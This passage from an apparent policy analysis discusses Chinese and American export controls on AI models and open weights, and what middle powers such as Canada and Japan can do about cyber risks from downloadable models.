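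Most open-weight releases would probably continue under Beijing's export controls. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says that licensing would be simpler for open-source exports and that the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account linked to state television as saying that licences for open-source releases would be automatic. The account said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights about two weeks later. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is leaving the supply open while making clear that it can cut off that supply.

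Under an automatic licence, the government learns of a release but does not judge its safety. Much of the draft protects Chinese secrets, which does not help foreign users such as a hospital in Canada. The exception is its rules on hacking. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for discovering vulnerabilities. It is unclear how this would apply to a general model such as K3.1 Pro, which can probably do both but was not built only for hacking.

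The controls would not cover access through APIs, websites and apps. If China used the controls to stop open releases, foreign businesses could still pay to use its best models through these services. The Chinese developers could then monitor misuse, but the businesses would lose the independence of running a private copy.

### The American debate

The United States has never had a working control on published weights. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the official reason, that the economic and social benefits of publication "currently outweigh the risks". The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open model, so every stronger open release would have exempted some closed models. The government rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take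 effect, and Cheung and Wang found no replacement.

The current debate is largely about putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts what others may send to listed companies. According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), an official panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models on a large scale, and the treasury secretary said that sanctions and listings were possible. China's Ministry of Commerce called the threats a form of "AI hegemonism" and pointed out that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

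A listing could make it harder for Moonshot to buy American technology for its next model, but it would not in itself forbid anyone from downloading K3. It may also do little for safety, because much of the campaign behind it is commercially motivated. Uren cites a source close to the administration who says the leading American developers or their allies lobby for a ban on open models every three to five months. Dean Ball of OpenAI has argued that open weights discourage investment in frontier models, but Truth on the Market rejects this as a misunderstanding of how markets create value.

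Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right points in the chain. Chips are the most obvious point. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) reports that the United States listed seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand in November because of a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips. The United States did not claim in the rule that any diversion had occurred. The companies now need a licence for all goods and technology under American export rules, and officials will normally refuse it.

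Chip controls can delay a developer but have no effect on models it has already published. The controls may even encourage open releases. Cheung and Wang argue that China supports open weights partly because it lacks computing power. Foreign developers improve the models for free, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to them. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power.

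The American government has also applied export controls to closed models. On 12 June, it required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Khawam explains that Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality. The government later reversed its decision.

A Lawfare article describes how others used the episode. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised that customers anywhere could download it. Rio de Janeiro's city government then published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and Japan's Sakana promoted its own model as free of export-control risk. The article treats all three announcements as responses to American policy. That may be true of the marketing, but models take time to train, so the projects must have begun earlier. The order still gave every foreign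 user of an American model a good reason to keep an open one in reserve.

### What this leaves to middle powers

The UK, Japan, Korea and Canada cannot issue or refuse a Chinese export licence, but they can protect the people and systems that attackers target. The victim of a cyberattack is within the country even when the attacker is not. Suppose that Canada required hospitals, utilities and other important organisations to install urgent security fixes faster, and that these organisations suffer 60% of the $100 million of damage. If half comply and faster fixes prevent 40% of the damage, the saving is

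$100 million × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = $12 million.

If attackers then did $3 million more damage to less protected targets, the rule would still save $9 million, 36 times as much as the rule on hosts. These figures are also invented, and a hospital may struggle to update old equipment. But the comparison does not depend on the exact numbers, because a Canadian law applies to a much larger share of the victims than of the attackers.

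The lag between closed and open models gives governments some warning. If a closed model can break into a type of system, a downloadable one may be able to do so about six months later. A national testing institute could use that time to find out which local systems are vulnerable and help their owners fix them. The warning is shorter if the best closed models are secret or a foreign government blocks access to them. Many organisations also take longer than six months to replace a vulnerable system.

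Governments can also prepare for an end to open releases. K3's weights fit on an external hard drive, so a public body could keep a verified copy for almost nothing, though maintaining the hardware and staff to run it would cost far more. A stored model also falls behind newer ones, so agencies need products that work with several models. Lawfare compares dependence on Chinese models with Ethiopia's experience of Chinese telecoms equipment. Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to recover some bargaining power.

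A national ban on open models would give up these benefits for very little protection, because it would remove the models from Canadian hospitals and universities while attackers abroad kept their copies. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, also question whether anyone could implement such a ban and how it would affect digital sovereignty.

Countries gain most from acting together when people can avoid a rule by going abroad. If the EU, the UK, Japan, Korea, Canada and Australia all required hosts to check who rents large numbers of chips, more attackers would face a check and fewer could switch to a host that doesn't require one. In the earlier example, raising reach from 5% to 40% would prevent $14 million of damage. Even if $8 million of that damage still happened through hosts in other countries, the rule would save $6 million instead of $250,000.

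Middle powers could also try to influence the states that control releases. In July, 21 Asia-Pacific economies endorsed open-source AI with "strong security assurance" in a statement agreed in Chengdu, according to theCUBE Research. The group includes Australia, Canada, Japan and Korea, as well as China and the United States. The phrase is vague enough for everyone to accept, but middle powers could propose a specific meaning, such as testing a model with its refusals removed before publishing its weights.

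China might agree for its own reasons. Webster thinks a growing cyber threat to Chinese interests could persuade Beijing to tighten control, and the commerce ministry has said its draft is partly meant to prevent AI from creating malicious software. Middle powers could share evidence of attacks that used Chinese open models and ask Beijing to license the most capable models only after such a test. They have little to offer in exchange, so the request would probably succeed only if Beijing already saw the same danger to China's own hospitals and power grids.
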